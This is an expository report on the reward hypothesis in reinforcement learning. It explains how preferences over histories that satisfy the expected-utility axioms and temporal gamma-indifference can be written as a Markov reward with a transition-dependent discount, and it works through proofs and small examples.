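# The reward hypothesis and temporal discounting: when preferences over histories can be written as a bounded reward on actions and observations

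## What does the reward hypothesis claim, and how is it made precise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to reach a goal by trial and error. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and its environment, meaning everything outside its control, responds with the next observation. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. The agent also receives a number at each step, called the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly can set the reward at −1 for every step the robot spends inside. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

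What counts is reward over the long run, and the long run needs a rule of arithmetic. A game of chess ends, so its rewards have a plain total. A robot that runs a power station does not stop, and if it earns 1 at every step its total is infinite, as is the total of a better robot that earns 2. The usual remedy is a discount, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward:

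r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first robot's total is 10 and the second's is 20, so they can be compared again. Because outcomes usually depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected value of the discounted sum, which is its average weighted by probability.

The reward hypothesis is the claim that everything people call "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number, as opposed to a list of numbers for safety, speed, cost and so on. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, put this statement on his web page in 2004, and the computer scientist Michael Littman took it up in 2017. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit both men, and Sutton himself has credited Littman with the suggestion. Abel,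 Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, though they concede that it is hardly one. They write that it was meant to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected-utility hypothesis had done earlier, but that researchers often presuppose it.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different thesis, that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that exhibits most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. That thesis concerns the behaviour that results from pursuing reward, while the reward hypothesis concerns only how goals are described. A person could accept that every goal has a matching reward and still doubt that pursuing any of these rewards would produce language. A person could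 also consistently believe that pursuing reward would produce language but that some goals have no matching reward.

The two theses are connected by a definition of intelligence. John McCarthy, who helped to found artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton gave the same definition in an interview on AIhub. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that anyone who accepts both this definition and the reward hypothesis has to conclude that solving reinforcement learning would suffice for building AI. The hypothesis therefore matters a good deal, but as stated it is too imprecise to be true or false.

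### Why the sentence needs definitions

The first phrase to make precise is "cumulative sum", because Sutton's sentence gives no rule for adding rewards. Suppose a machine must choose between two routines that repeat forever. The first gives rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the second gives 0, 2, 0, 2. With discount factor γ, their totals are 1/(1 − γ²) and 2γ/(1 − γ²). The first routine is better if γ is below one half, the second is better if γ is above one half, and they tie at exactly one half. The same rewards can therefore describe opposite goals, depending on how they are added.

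"Goals" is also unclear, since a goal could be a ranking of outcomes, such as whether a parcel arrives, or a ranking of ways of behaving. "Well thought of" could mean only that the reward and the goal pick out the same best policy, or that they agree on every comparison between policies. If the goal ranks three policies first, second and third, and the reward gives them totals of 3, 1 and 2, the reward meets the first condition but not the second. The meaning of "received" matters too, because a signal that may depend on the whole past can express far more than one that depends only on the latest step. Until these terms are defined, a counterexample to one reading of the hypothesis need not refute the others.

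Bowling and colleagues make the reward hypothesis precise with four numbered assumptions, one for each part of its wording that needs interpreting. The assumptions are readings of English phrases, so nobody can prove them. But we can ask whether each reading is fair and what it rules out before any theorem is applied.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues start with a finite set of observations and a finite set of actions. A transition, written t, is one observation followed by one action, and T is the set of all transitions. A history is a finite sequence of transitions. With two observations and three actions, there are six transitions, 36 histories of length two, and about 60 million of length ten. Histories can have any finite length, so there are infinitely many of them. The empty history, before anything has happened, is written ε. (Bowling and colleagues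 first define histories as having length at least one, but their main theorem needs ε.) Putting a transition t in front of a history h gives a longer history, t·h. They prove their results only for finite sets of observations and actions, but suspect that the results extend to countably infinite ones.

The world and the agent may both behave randomly, so we need to compare lotteries over histories as well as single histories. Here, a lottery is a probability distribution that gives positive probability to only finitely many histories. If A and B are lotteries, then pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that draws from A with probability p and from B otherwise. The lottery t·A draws a history from A and puts t in front of it.

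Assumption 1 is that a goal is a preference relation on lotteries, read as "at least as good as". If each of two lotteries is at least as good as the other, the holder of the goal is indifferent between them. This assumption allows the relation to have cycles or leave pairs of lotteries unranked. The axioms, introduced later, rule these out.

Assumption 1 does not mention the environment, and this is the most consequential choice in the construction. Suppose a robot observes at each step whether a door is open or shut, and its policy is to push when the door is open and wait when it is shut. In one building the door is open with probability 0.7 at every step, independently of the past. After two steps the policy has produced a lottery in which the robot has pushed twice with probability 0.49, pushed once with probability 0.42 and waited twice with probability 0.09. In a second building, where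 the door is open with probability 0.2, the same policy gives 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. In general, the probability of a history is the product, over all its steps, of the environment's probability for the observation and the policy's probability for the action, each given everything before it. The goal, say a preference for more pushes through open doors, is the same in both buildings, but the lotteries the robot can bring about are different.

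Assumption 2 extends the ranking of lotteries to policies. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, for every n from some point on, the lottery it produces after n steps is at least as good as the other's. This also lets a theory built on finite histories cover agents that never stop.

Two policies that differ only in situations that never arise produce the same lotteries, so nobody with a goal in this sense can prefer one to the other. For example, an employer might compare two guards whom no one will ever offer a bribe, and prefer the one who would have refused it to the one who would have taken it. Assumptions 1 and 2 together forbid this preference if the chance of a bribe is zero, but allow it if there is any chance, because the lotteries then differ. Whether this restriction is a defect depends on whether one thinks character is part of what a goal is about. It seems minor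 for most engineering purposes.

### The sum, the signal and the agreement

Assumption 3 supplies the missing rule of addition. There is a reward r(t), a number for each transition, and a discount function γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 for each transition, by which that transition scales everything after it. If the transitions of a history are t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the value of a policy over n steps is the expected value of the first n terms of

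r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

A policy is at least as good as another under the reward if its value is at least as high for every n from some point on, the same pattern as in Assumption 2. Suppose three transitions have rewards of 2, 3 and 10, and the first has a discount of 0.9 and the second a discount of 0. The total is 2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 × 10 = 4.7, because the second transition's discount removes all later rewards but doesn't affect its own.

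Bowling and colleagues take this transition-dependent discount from earlier work by Martha White because it covers several common objectives. If γ(t) has the same value below 1 for every transition, the formula is the ordinary discounted sum. If γ(t) is always 1, it is a running total of reward. They show that a policy with a higher average reward per step eventually has a higher running total, so the formula also covers the average-reward objective. A transition with discount 0 acts as the end of an episode, such as checkmate in chess. Someone who defends the hypothesis for one of these objectives and someone who attacks it for another can therefore write both objectives in the same notation.

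The reward in Assumption 3 is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest transition. This is how the assumption interprets the word "received" in the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues observe that if the reward could depend on the entire history, the hypothesis would hold trivially for any preference that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility. But computing such a reward can require perfect memory, which a bounded agent may not have. The substantial question is which preferences a Markov reward can express.

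Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases by who holds the preferences. With subjective goals, the agent holds them and can compute the reward from its own observations. With objective goals, a designer holds them, and she sends the agent a number at each step based on her own observations. She may see more than the agent does. For instance, she may see a robot's true position when the robot has only a blurred camera image. The same definitions then apply to her histories instead of the agent's. Because the agent would ordinarily receive a reward but no separate discount, in their account the designer applies the discount before she sends the number. With a discount of 0.9 on each transition, a reward of 5 at the third step reaches the agent as 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. The agent then adds up the numbers it receives. Bowling and colleagues note that sending the reward r and the discount γ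 separately might give another plausible account.

Assumption 4 defines "well thought of". For any preference relation on lotteries, there are a reward and a discount function that rank policies exactly as the goal does. This is the strict reading from before, so the two rankings must match on every pair of policies, including ties, and not just on which policy is best.

If the hypothesis is stated "for any preference relation", it is false, because Assumption 1 allows cyclic preferences, which no numerical ranking can represent. Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem shows that a preference relation has a matching reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms: the four standard axioms of expected utility and a new one, temporal γ-indifference, which governs how the strength of a preference changes when the same transition is added to the start of both options. The reward can be derived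 from the preferences alone, without any knowledge of the environment, so the robot needs only one reward for the two buildings.

The five axioms are sufficient for the hypothesis as stated in Assumption 4, but slightly stronger than necessary, because the theorem is about lotteries and Assumption 4 is about policies. If a reward and a goal agree about all lotteries, they agree about all policies. But they can agree about all policies and still disagree about some lotteries, because the rule for policies only compares lotteries over histories of equal length. For example, suppose a person ranks histories by their undiscounted total of rewards, plus a bonus of 5 for any history exactly two transitions long. The bonus violates the fifth axiom. Yet whenever she compares two policies after n steps, both get the bonus or neither does, so the plain rewards rank policies exactly as she would. The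 axioms are both necessary and sufficient for the theorem's stronger requirement that the reward reproduce the whole ranking of lotteries.

### The alternative of ranking behaviour

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had given "goals" a different meaning. In the set-up of Abel and colleagues, a designer uses reward to convey a task to a learner in a given environment with finitely many states. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on those states and the learner's actions in them. The task takes one of three forms: a set of acceptable policies, which must all score higher than the rest; a ranking of policies; or a ranking of trajectories, which are courses of events in that environment. For each form, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward can convey. They also gave an efficient procedure that decides whether a suitable reward exists for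 any finite environment and task, and produces one if it does.

These results do not contradict those of 2023, because the two define a goal differently. In 2021 a goal was mostly a matter of how to behave, and it made sense only relative to a particular environment. For example, "go round the grid" is not a task for an agent whose environment has no grid. By 2023 a goal was a ranking of what might happen, defined before any environment is specified. The intermediate step came from Pitis in 2019 and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh in 2022, who applied the axioms of expected utility to sequential decisions. The 2022 work used preferences over trajectories in a controlled Markov process, where the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next.

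Bowling and colleagues defend the change by appealing to McCarthy's definition, which equates intelligence with the computation involved in achieving goals. If the goal is already a policy, the agent only has to carry it out or rewrite it in another form, which takes almost none of that computation. An agent whose goal is a ranking of histories must still find out how its environment works and how to act in it. This argument is strong against the first two kinds of task but much weaker against the third, because a ranking of trajectories is already close to a ranking of histories, except that the length is fixed and the environment is given.

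A designer who cares about how an agent does a task can still express this through preferences over histories, because histories include the agent's actions. For example, the designer can prefer a history in which a robot carries a tray gently to one in which it sprints and delivers the same tray. Preferences over histories leave out only the parts of a policy that don't show up in any possible history.

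### Reward as a notation

Since the verdict on the hypothesis depends so much on what a goal is, it helps to ask what a reward function is. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) answer with a distinction from linguistics. Syntax is the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, and semantics is what the expression means. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. On this view, rewards are syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and neither does the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4. Such numbers acquire a meaning once there is a rule for combining them across time and across possible outcomes, and the resulting values refer to a preference.

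Different sets of numbers can express the same preference. In expected utility theory, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes rank all lotteries over them exactly as utilities of 10, 30 and 50 do. Abel and Ho give a second example from the practice of reinforcement learning. A runner whose goal is a marathon under four hours may reward herself for each day on which she improves on the day before. If that is all she adds, her best plan is to alternate between getting slower and getting faster so that she can collect the reward repeatedly. If she also penalizes herself by the right amount for getting slower, the intermediate rewards don't change her original best plan. A long-known theorem specifies the form that such additions must take, and Abel and Ho interpret it as a rule for changing the wording of a goal while keeping its meaning.

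On this view, the reward hypothesis is about whether a given notation can express every meaning of a given kind, so the answer depends on both the notation and the kind of meaning. The 2023 work counts one policy as better than another if its outcomes are eventually preferable. Abel and Ho accordingly call this rule "one natural view" but "again just one choice", and they suspect that the work's assumptions tying value to preference are only the first of many worth exploring. They tabulate eleven ways of stating goals, including temporal logic, constraints and small programs that output rewards, and class eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Average reward is among the eight, although Bowling and colleagues built Assumption 3 to include it. "Markov reward" in the table presumably means the ordinary discounted sum. If so, the same label covers notations of different expressive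 power, depending on how the rewards are added up.

Abel and Ho prove no new theorem, but their framing changes the status of the premises of the 2023 Markov Reward Theorem. The theorem still holds if a reader rejects Assumption 1 or 2, so it does not show that goals are preferences over histories. The choice to start from preferences is also open to question. In 2024 Abel and colleagues called preferences "just another language" for goals and thought there were probably others. Two years later, Abel and Ho speculated that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. If they are right, the dispute over the reward hypothesis is about which preferences a goal may involve, which is a question about axioms.

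## What do the four expected-utility axioms give on their own?

Even without temporal γ-indifference, a goal that satisfies the other four axioms can be expressed in numbers. These axioms go back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a person choosing among lotteries acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility. According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, today's wording derives from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen, and the original list had no explicit independence axiom.

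### The four axioms

Suppose a delivery robot's owner compares three histories: a parcel arrives on time, arrives late, or gets lost. Let A, B and C be any lotteries over histories.

- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. The owner can rank a certain late arrival against a fair coin toss between "on time" and "lost", even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If on time beats late and late beats lost, then on time beats lost.
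- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C. If on time beats late, then a 10% chance of on time beats a 10% chance of late, provided the parcel gets lost in the other 90% of cases either way.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some probability p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. The owner might be indifferent between a certain late arrival and an 80% chance of on time with a 20% chance of loss.

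Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to compare them. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who likes an apple and a banana equally and someone who cannot compare justice with mercy. The usual argument for transitivity is that a person with cyclic preferences would accept a series of trades that each look like an improvement to her but together leave her worse off than when she began.

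Most of what the four axioms give comes from independence, which can reduce a hard comparison to an easier one. Fishburn (1970) gives an example in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. One lottery pays $50 with probability 0.10, $80 with probability 0.45 and $100 with probability 0.45. Another pays nothing with probability 0.02, $80 with probability 0.45 and $100 with probability 0.53. Few people have a firm preference between them. But both lotteries include a 90% chance of the same fair toss between $80 and $100. The remaining 10% gives $50 for certain in the first lottery, and an 80% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing in the second. By independence, a person's preference between these two alternatives determines their preference between the full lotteries.

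Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that someone has tossed the coin but not yet revealed the result. If the coin has selected the shared part, C, the choice makes no difference, so the chooser should decide as if it had selected the other part. This argument requires the other part to have nonzero probability. If C had all the weight, both mixtures would be C, and the axiom would make the chooser indifferent between every pair of lotteries. The axiom as stated in that paper accidentally allows this case, as does the version on HET Website.

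Some goals break these axioms, such as the lexicographic goals in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), where no gain on a lower priority can make up for a loss on a higher one.

### From break-even probabilities to a utility

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each history, such that A is at least as good as B if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B. A ranking by expected utility satisfies the axioms because any two numbers can be compared, numbers do not form cycles, mixing in the same C adds the same amount to both sides, and an average moves smoothly from one end to the other as the weights change. The converse, which requires building u from the preferences, is harder to prove.

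With finitely many histories, we can construct the utility function from the best and worst histories. In the robot example, we set u(on time) = 1 and u(lost) = 0. The owner was indifferent between a late arrival and a lottery with an 80% chance of on time and a 20% chance of lost, so u(late) = 0.8. By independence, replacing "late" with this lottery in a fair coin toss between late and on time doesn't change how good the toss is. The toss is therefore as good as a lottery that gives on time with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 and lost otherwise. Its expected utility is also 0.9. Similarly, every lottery over the three histories is as good as some mixture of the best and the worst. Independence also implies that a mixture with a higher chance of the best history is better, so expected utility ranks all the lotteries in the owner's order of preference.

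Published versions of the theorem often cover only finitely many outcomes. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the result for lotteries over finitely many trajectories. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof for a finite set of outcomes, checked in the proof assistant Lean 4. Peterson's textbook proof, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, begins by choosing a best and a worst prize, which exist because the set of prizes is finite.

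There are infinitely many histories, however, and they may have no best or worst member. If the owner always prefers one more delivered parcel, then for every history there is a better one. The construction must therefore start in the middle. Choose any two histories that are not equally good, call the better one s and the worse one r, and set u(s) = 1 and u(r) = 0. Every other history h falls into one of three cases:

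- If h lies between r and s, find the α at which h is as good as αs + (1 − α)r. Then u(h) = α.
- If h is better than s, find the α at which s is as good as αh + (1 − α)r. Then 1 = αu(h), so u(h) = 1/α.
- If h is worse than r, find the α at which r is as good as αs + (1 − α)h. Then 0 = α + (1 − α)u(h), so u(h) = −α/(1 − α).

For example, let s be "on time" and r be "lost". Suppose the owner is indifferent between one certain punctual delivery and a lottery that gives a history with many deliveries with probability 0.25 and a lost parcel otherwise. That history has utility 1/0.25 = 4. If she is also indifferent between a lost parcel and a lottery that gives a punctual delivery with probability 0.75 and a broken shop window with probability 0.25, the broken window has utility −0.75/0.25 = −3.

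Expected utility still ranks every lottery correctly when the histories have no best or worst, because each lottery gives positive probability to only finitely many histories. Comparing two lotteries therefore involves a finite set of histories, which has a best and a worst member even after we add r and s. The finite construction works on this set, and after rescaling so that u(s) = 1 and u(r) = 0, its utilities agree with those from the three cases. Fishburn proves the theorem in much this way, first for everything ranked between two unequal lotteries and then for wider and wider intervals. His version covers finite-support lotteries over any set of outcomes, including histories, and does not require utilities to be bounded above or below.

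If every history is exactly as good as every other, no unequal pair exists, and u is simply constant.

### What is arbitrary about the utility

The preferences don't determine the values 1 and 0 for s and r, and any other two numbers would do as long as s gets the larger. Once these two are chosen, everything else follows. If v is another utility whose expectation ranks lotteries correctly, and h is as good as αs + (1 − α)r, then

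(v(h) − v(r)) / (v(s) − v(r)) = α = (u(h) − u(r)) / (u(s) − u(r)).

The other two cases give similar equations, so v(h) = a·u(h) + b for every history, where a is positive and b is any number. The earlier utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 10, 30, 50 are related in this way, with a = 20 and b = 10. Shifting the zero changes the ratio of two utilities, so it makes no sense to say that one history is twice as good as another. We can still say that the step from lost to late is four times the step from late to on time, because the ratio of those differences, 0.8 to 0.2, is the same on every permitted scale.

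Bowling and colleagues give a proof of this uniqueness in an appendix, but it starts by choosing a best and a worst outcome, which may not exist among histories. Uniqueness still holds without them, since Fishburn's proof requires only two unequal lotteries. From here on, this report sets the utility of the empty history to zero, u(ε) = 0, so only the size of the unit remains free.

### A reward for each step of each history

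The utility u scores whole histories, while reinforcement learning needs a number at every step. Bowling and colleagues obtain one by subtraction. Write h·t for the history h followed by the transition t. The reward for t after h is the change in utility that t brings:

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Now add up the rewards along a history of three transitions, without any discount:

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε) = u(t₁t₂t₃).

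In a sum of any length, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the final utility remains. A policy's expected total reward over n steps therefore equals the expected utility of the lottery it produces after n steps, and the reward ranks policies exactly as the goal does. This is why the reward hypothesis holds trivially if the reward can depend on the entire past.

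The rewards split u into one amount per step and add no information to it. They do not determine a discount factor either. To use a factor of 0.5, for example, we can double the reward at the second step, quadruple it at the third and so on, and every discounted total will equal the original undiscounted one. Writing the goal as rewards does not make it any shorter, since each history may need its own reward.

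Computing such rewards can require perfect memory. Suppose the agent can only press a key or wait, and the goal is for its record of presses and waits to read the same forwards and backwards. The agent must distinguish all records of the same length. If it confused two of them, it would compute a wrong reward at some point while adding the mirror image of one record or the other. After n steps there are 2ⁿ possible records, so the agent needs n bits of memory to tell them apart.

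An agent may need the same memory to choose actions as to compute rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an agent that reaches a middle state by one of two routes and leaves it by one of two exits. The four axioms allow it to prefer the first exit if it came by the first route and the second exit if it came by the second. An agent with these preferences must remember its route to choose well, even though the middle state contains all the information relevant to predicting what happens next.

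Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how much of the past such an agent can safely forget. The paper studies decisions over a fixed number of periods, where tastes may depend on earlier consumption, as with habits. Haskell's method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every shared plan for the future, and remain equivalent after every shared next step. The merged classes are the smallest memory that, together with the physical state, lets the agent evaluate plans step by step. This memory is much smaller than the full history for some preferences, but for others no histories merge and the agent has to remember the full history.

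### Pressing a key exactly once

Some goals require very little memory but still can't be expressed as a fixed reward for each transition. For example, suppose an agent always observes the same thing and can either press a key or wait. Its goal is to press the key exactly once, so a history has utility 1 if it contains exactly one press and 0 otherwise. This goal satisfies all four axioms because it ranks lotteries by expected utility, which here is the probability of exactly one press.

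Suppose the agent waits, presses, waits and then presses twice more. The formula gives these rewards:

| Step | Action | Utility so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | press | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | wait | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | press | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | press | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0, which is the utility of a history with three presses. In general, the first press earns +1, the second earns −1, and waiting and all later presses earn 0.

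The rewards are also correct when the agent acts at random. If it tosses a fair coin at each of two steps to decide whether to press, its expected reward at the first step is 0.5. At the second step it presses for the first time with probability 0.25 and for the second time with probability 0.25, so the +1 and −1 rewards cancel in expectation. The expected total is 0.5, the probability of exactly one press. A policy that waits once and then presses earns 1.

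To compute these rewards, the agent only needs to know whether it has pressed the key zero times, once, or more than once. Its latest transition does not contain this information, because every press is the same transition even though presses earn three different rewards. If every press earned the same reward and the agent simply added them up, a reward of 1 for the first press would make two presses worth 2, but the goal makes them worth 0.

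The four axioms cannot rule out such a goal because they treat each history as a separate item, regardless of the transitions it shares with others. For example, they don't constrain how the utility of "press, press" relates to the utility of "press". To get one reward per transition, we need an axiom that relates the ranking of two futures to the ranking of the same futures after a shared first step.

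## What does temporal γ-indifference require, and how does it produce a reward on single transitions?

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which provides the missing link between histories. Roughly, if we put the same transition in front of two lotteries, the strength of the preference between them changes by a factor that depends only on that transition. But a preference relation only ranks lotteries, so we first need to explain what the "strength" of a preference could mean.

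### Comparing strengths with one choice

Suppose we want to say that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D, where α is positive. With a utility function, this is

u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C).

Now divide both sides by 1 + α, so that the weights on each side add up to 1. Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, and the equation holds exactly when the person is indifferent between these two:

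- A with probability 1/(1 + α), and D otherwise;
- B with probability 1/(1 + α), and C otherwise.

This last statement doesn't involve u, so we can find out whether one preference is α times as strong as another by offering a single choice between two lotteries.

The delivery robot's owner assigned utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 to a parcel that arrives on time, arrives late or gets lost, so the difference in utility between late and lost is four times the difference between on time and late. Here A and D are both "late", B is "lost", C is "on time", and α is 4. The first lottery gives a late parcel for certain, and the second gives a lost parcel with probability 0.2 and an on-time parcel with probability 0.8. The owner gave "late" a utility of 0.8 because they were indifferent between these two lotteries.

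The idea is much older than reinforcement learning. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride, Marion and colleagues, 2019) describes how the philosopher Frank Ramsey tested whether two differences in utility are equal. He used the case α = 1, in which both lotteries are fifty-fifty gambles. The gambles had to depend on an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the person in itself.

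### The axiom

To get the axiom, we compare the preference between t·A and t·B with the preference between A and B. Temporal γ-indifference holds if there is a discount function γ, which assigns each transition a number from 0 to 1, such that for every transition t and all lotteries A and B, the holder of the goal is indifferent between

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

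In terms of utility, this means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

For example, let t be an hour in a queue, A a concert and B a film, and let γ(t) = 0.5. The first lottery gives a queue followed by the concert with probability 2/3, and the film without a queue with probability 1/3. The second gives a queue followed by the film with probability 2/3, and the concert without a queue with probability 1/3. The chance of queueing is the same in both. Someone who prefers the concert is more likely to get it in the first lottery, but in the second she would not have to queue for it. When γ(t) = 0.5, these two advantages balance exactly, so she is indifferent between the lotteries.

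The discount may differ from one transition to another, but for a given transition the same number must work for every pair A and B. This is the axiom's main restriction on preferences. Suppose a person gives a hot meal a utility of 10, a newspaper 2 and the empty history 0. After an hour's wait, the meal is worth 5, the newspaper is still worth 2, and the wait alone is worth 0. Comparing the meal with nothing requires a discount of 0.5 for the wait, while comparing the newspaper with nothing requires a discount of 1. No single number fits both comparisons, so these preferences violate the axiom.

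The wait does not change the order of the three options, so the violation appears only in choices that involve chance. Without the wait, a 30% chance of the meal is better than the newspaper, because 3 is more than 2. After the wait, the newspaper is better, because 2 is more than 1.5.

The goal of pressing a key exactly once violates the axiom more clearly. At the start, one press is better than none by 1, but after a first press, another press is worse than none by 1. The factor for "press" would therefore have to be −1, which is outside the permitted range.

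### Discounts of one and zero

If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries become fair coin tosses, one between t·A and B and the other between t·B and A. Bowling and colleagues interpret indifference here as having no preference over which history is delayed, even if one is much better than the other. The person faces the extra transition with probability one half in either toss, and she doesn't mind whether it comes before the concert or the film.

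With a discount below 1, she would rather have the queue in front of the film. In a fair toss, the expected utility of "queue then film, or concert" exceeds that of "queue then concert, or film" by

½[1 − γ(t)][u(A) − u(B)].

This is positive whenever she prefers the concert. The axiom restores indifference by making the outcomes with the queue more likely than those without it.

If γ(t) = 0, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so the axiom implies that t·A and t·B are equally good for all A and B, which means that nothing after t matters. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* calls such events terminal, though the process need not stop.

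### Does the discount measure impatience?

The axiom defines γ(t) through choices between lotteries, which also depend on attitudes to risk, so γ(t) may not measure patience alone. People have long disputed whether differences in von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measure strength of preference. Bouyssou and Vansnick's *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice* recalls the debates and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this utility to match a measure of strength of preference, up to the choice of zero and unit. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* also gives conditions, a key one being that if two acts differ in only one state of the world, how strongly a person prefers one to the other doesn't depend on the outcomes they share in other states.

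Suppose someone is indifferent between one week of holiday for certain and a gamble that gives two weeks with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. If two weeks have utility 1 and none has utility 0, one week has utility 0.6. The second week then adds only 0.4, so the discount factor for a week of holiday is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. This is so even if she sincerely says that she would enjoy the second week as much as the first and is only cautious about gambling.

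This discount has nothing to do with delay. If she is equally happy to take her holiday now or after an ordinary week at home, then an ordinary week has reward 0 and discount 1, and her utility depends only on how many weeks of holiday she gets, not on when she gets them. The theorem below still applies to her, because it uses only her choices between lotteries. A discount below 1 therefore doesn't show that a person is impatient.

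### The Markov Reward Theorem

The Markov Reward Theorem, which is Theorem 4.1 of Bowling and colleagues, states that a preference relation on lotteries satisfies the four expected-utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when there are a utility u, a reward r(t) for each transition and a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1 for each transition, such that expected utility ranks lotteries as the preference does, u(ε) = 0, and

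u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h.

The utility of a history is the reward for its first transition plus the discounted utility of the rest. The reward function r takes only the transition as input, so it is a Markov reward.

We first prove that the axioms imply the equation. By the four expected-utility axioms there is a utility u whose expectation ranks lotteries correctly, and we can shift it so that u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply temporal γ-indifference with A equal to a history h for certain and B equal to ε. Since t·ε is just t, the person is indifferent between

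- t·h with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and ε otherwise;
- t with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and h otherwise.

Indifferent lotteries have the same expected utility, so

[u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε)] / (1 + γ(t)) = [u(t) + γ(t)u(h)] / (1 + γ(t)).

Multiply both sides by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Because u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For the other direction, suppose that u, r and γ satisfy the equation and that expected utility ranks lotteries. The four expected-utility axioms then hold, as they do for any ranking by expected utility. To obtain the fifth, we first extend the equation from single histories to lotteries. Let A give history hᵢ with probability pᵢ. Then

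u(t·A) = Σ pᵢu(t·hᵢ) = Σ pᵢ[r(t) + γ(t)u(hᵢ)] = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The same holds for any other lottery B, so

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).

Rearranging gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

If we divide both sides by 1 + γ(t), the left side is the expected utility of the first lottery in the axiom and the right side is that of the second. The two are equal, so the person is indifferent between the lotteries, as temporal γ-indifference requires.

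### What the proof uses

The first half of the proof derives the equation by applying the axiom only to pairs in which one option is the empty history ε. The second half uses the equation to derive the axiom for all other pairs. Anyone who accepts the expected-utility axioms therefore needs to check the fifth axiom only for pairs of the form h and ε. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* likewise states the axiom for single histories, not for lotteries.

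When A and B are both one transition long, both lotteries in the axiom give a history of two transitions with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and one transition otherwise. When B is ε, the two lotteries have different mixes of lengths, so the holder of the goal must be able to weigh a longer history against a shorter one. Choices between policies never require this, so the axioms are slightly stronger than the reward hypothesis needs. Abel and Ho informally describe the theorem as giving the conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies. The axioms are sufficient for this but not necessary, because the earlier goal with a bonus for histories exactly two transitions long violates them even though a Markov reward can represent its preference over policies.

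The proof doesn't depend on the number of transitions being finite, so it also works for infinitely many. This supports the suspicion of Bowling and colleagues that their results extend beyond finite sets, at least for this theorem.

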